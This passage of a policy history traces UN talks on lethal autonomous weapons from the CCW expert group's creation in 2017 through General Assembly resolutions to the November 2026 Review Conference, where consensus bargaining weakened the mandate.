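The conference accepted the recommendation and set up the GGE, with ten days of meetings in 2017. In April many states had favoured about six weeks of meetings spread over two years. Ten days was the minimum the campaign had asked for in November 2015, and the work would start a year later than it had wanted. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE LAWS)* (2019) describes the group's task as examining issues related to the technology. The campaign had hoped that the conference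 would adopt a mandate to negotiate a protocol, but it did not.

The Initiative got the GGE it had asked for, but Austria, Croatia, Ireland, Sierra Leone and other governments had also argued for one since April 2015. The proposal was easier to accept than a ban because states could support it for different reasons. Germany had wanted a GGE that would propose transparency measures, and the Netherlands hoped it would work on peer review of national weapons reviews as well as on meaningful human control. Cuba wanted formal talks that would end in a legal agreement.

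## The formal talks from 2017, the consensus rule and the General Assembly

The GGE first met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017. It met for five days instead of the planned ten because its August session was cancelled for lack of money. On Wednesday 22 November, the opening day of the CCW's annual meeting, Williams spoke for the Initiative at a lunchtime side event on how to get from these talks to a ban.

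### The Initiative after 2017

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' flyer, *The Way Forward to a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2017), lists Williams, Noel Sharkey and Steve Goose as speakers and Mary Wareham as moderator. The campaign, by then a coalition of more than 65 organisations, promised delegates its assessment of the GGE's first session and its views on how to achieve a pre-emptive ban. Williams appeared as the Initiative's speaker, but the campaign ran the event and set its programme.

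The Nobel Women's Initiative's *Strategic Directions 2023-2027* criticises "persistent, pervasive militarism" and world military spending of over $2 trillion in 2022, but none of the three results it sets out to achieve concerns a particular kind of weapon. The three are bolder women's movements, decision-makers who act on the priorities of women activists, and more media attention for those activists.

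The Initiative still wanted a ban. The Nobel Women's Initiative's *Pathways to Lasting Peace and Justice* (2025), a long statement its laureates published on 17 September, is mostly about Gaza, Ukraine, Iran, Sudan and women's part in making peace. It has one line on autonomous weapons, a demand that governments "Ban lethal autonomous weapons and advance nuclear disarmament". The laureates did not say where governments should negotiate the ban, and they mentioned neither the CCW nor the General Assembly's work on the subject. They were more specific about disinformation, for which they wanted a binding UN treaty.

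The Initiative's list of press coverage also includes a February 2024 article in the German *Tagesspiegel Background* whose headline means "You cannot surrender to a machine". Judging by the headline, one of the laureates was still speaking about these weapons. In June 2025, the Initiative devoted a press release to landmines, when several European governments were planning to leave the treaty Williams had helped to win.

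Williams made her sharpest remark about consensus, that it meant "dictatorship by one", in April 2016, before the GGE existed. It is unclear whether she or the Initiative commented publicly on the deadlock that followed. The campaign often did, but on behalf of the whole coalition.

### What the GGE could and could not agree

The GGE's main early result was a list of eleven guiding principles, completed in 2019. States agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, since nobody can hand accountability to a machine. The principles created no new obligations, which helps explain why every state could accept them.

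The group next had to develop a "normative and operational framework" and report to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, the group's members could not agree on a report, so the chair published a summary instead. Like the documents from the informal meetings, the summary did not commit any state to anything, although the formal talks had gone on for four years.

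The campaign wanted the Review Conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty. States instead gave the GGE ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (decision reprinted in UN 2022). The group could take the CCW's existing protocols as an example, so a treaty remained one possibility among several. A government opposed to a treaty could accept that wording without giving anything up. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, wrote that after eight years of discussion the mandate fell "shockingly short of the outcome the world needs".

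The 2023 mandate, for "elements of an instrument", went a little further and allowed more time. The GGE was to finish before the end of 2025 if it could, but its report was not due until the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026, and the group used all three years. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* explains that this was the group's first three-year mandate.

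Meanwhile, the annual meetings that supervised the talks came to do very little. The 2024 meeting was held informally because Russia objected to observers. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the draft final report. Reaching Critical Will reported that the president, Arthur Sewankambo Kafeero of Uganda, had accepted the post on the understanding that the meeting would be short. Such a short meeting gave delegations little to object to, but no time to discuss autonomous weapons.

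By August 2026, over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft elements, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (UN transcript).

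The report describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as one that can kill and that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. This description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time. The report says states should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the type of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

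These details come from an article in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which also gives the ICRC's view of the adopted text. The ICRC was less happy with the adopted text than with the draft, and said the group had restated general principles of law without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. The final version left out a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, which had wide support. It also left out a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which was much closer to what the laureates had asked for in 2014.

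### The turn to the General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly, states can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so no single government can stop one. But the resolution is only a recommendation, and a state that votes against it need not follow it. All 193 UN members take part, compared with 128 in the CCW. The Assembly can also discuss human rights and the use of autonomous weapons by police, which Williams had raised in 2015.

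Every autumn from 2023, Austria and other supporters of a treaty brought a resolution on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly's disarmament committee. All the Assembly's member states sit on the committee, and they vote again in the full Assembly a few weeks later.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
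| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Open consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

The number of supporters barely changed in these years, although the requests became more demanding. The largest change was by the United States, which voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 and against those of 2025 and 2026. Russia opposed all four. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the other opponents in October 2026 as Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China abstained.

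The consultations took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. They let governments outside the CCW speak and allowed discussion of ethics, human rights and the risk of armed groups getting these weapons. Nobody had a mandate to negotiate there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but in March of that year In den Bosch told reporters that states would realistically miss the deadline, according to ThePrint.

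So far, treaty supporters have used the Assembly mainly to put pressure on the CCW. The clearest case is the resolution of October 2026, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The committee adopted it 18 days before the Review Conference opened. Five states voted against it. All but North Korea belong to the CCW, and any one of those four could prevent negotiations in Geneva by refusing.

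### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee dealing with the mandate, proposed that the GGE negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of meetings in each of the next two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, instead of repeating the same discussion. The campaign also wanted a one-year deadline. It called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

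The United States explained its opposition in a working paper of 4 November. It preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The point about revision is reasonable, since treaties are slow to change. The point about speed fits poorly with the American timetable, under which the GGE would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031. A protocol drafted by 2028 would still need ratification, but it might well have been in force for some states by then. Ronald Arkin made the same claim about civilians in 2014, and it supports allowing some autonomous weapons more than it counts against rules for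 all of them.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November. By midweek the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The news agency AFP put the number at around 100 (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Geo News, 2026). Even so, states failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the week.

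*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the mandate shrank. Magnus Løvold favours a treaty, and much of the bargaining he describes took place behind closed doors. He reports that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday and that by Thursday evening all the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".

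On Friday afternoon the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. During the night this became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol. A later version dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone and the text read "elaborate", and the talks ended after four.

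Other accounts support the main points. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Geo News attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition, and the Associated Press reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular, in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). According to 日本時事新聞, the final document does not contain the word "negotiate" or identify the objectors or their reasons.

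Russia's motives are therefore much less clear than the American ones. Løvold heard that the head of the Russian delegation had said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. This is hearsay, and even if true it would explain only why the delegation could not accept them. Russia had earlier said that it preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

Many states gave way to a few because the GGE's mandate was about to run out, and without a new text there would have been no further talks in the CCW. That would have been a serious loss for governments that wanted a treaty, but it would hardly have mattered to a government that did not want one. The majority therefore preferred each concession to no agreement, and Russia could wait for the next concession. The campaign had advised states to reject a mandate like this, but none of them blocked it, although the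 consensus rule allowed any of them to do so.

日本時事新聞 finds some progress in the adopted mandate compared with the earlier ones, because the GGE had been collecting elements and must now write the instrument itself. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. It is to set out how the laws of war apply to these weapons, consider whether those laws need developing, and recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

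Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. That is roughly right for Russia but too strong for the United States, which had wanted states to settle on a non-binding text and had asked for a five-year mandate. A diplomat at the talks told AFP that the military powers had created many obstacles to a protocol, but that states could still agree on one and had at least kept the mandate short. The chance of agreement is small because the GGE must adopt its 2028 recommendation by consensus, and the CCW's members must then accept it by consensus too.

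### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The usual argument for staying in the CCW is that it includes the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, and a weapons treaty is most useful if it binds the states that build the weapons. Three months before the conference, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, said it offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules would work only if the states with advanced technology helped to make them. This is a practical worry for Japan, because a treaty without its neighbours China and Russia would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

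Recent experience with landmines gives some support to this argument. The Mine Ban Treaty is the campaigners' favourite example of success outside the CCW, but Russia never joined it, and European states have been withdrawing because they feel threatened by Russia. States find it hard to keep a ban when war seems likely and their most dangerous neighbour has not accepted it.

But each CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the 128 CCW members had joined the one on blinding lasers. Russia could allow a protocol on autonomous weapons to be adopted and then decline to join it. The consensus rule gives the military powers a say over the rules that other states adopt for themselves, and in November 2026 they used the rule to keep even the word "prohibitions" out of a mandate.

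The General Assembly has bypassed this kind of obstruction before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that needed consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. China abstained in that vote and joined the treaty seven years later. But states that have the weapons may not join a treaty made this way. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states negotiated under an Assembly mandate in 2017.

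The arms trade is probably the closer parallel for autonomous weapons, because most governments do not depend on these weapons for their survival or have large stocks of them yet. That could change while the GGE works towards 2028, as Williams warned in 2015.

After the conference the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and renewed its call for a treaty. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to look elsewhere. Belgium, one of the seven governments behind the one-year proposal, had warned in October that failure "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence in the capacity of the CCW". These governments could negotiate elsewhere without leaving the CCW, as Canada and Norway did when they led the talks that banned landmines and cluster munitions.
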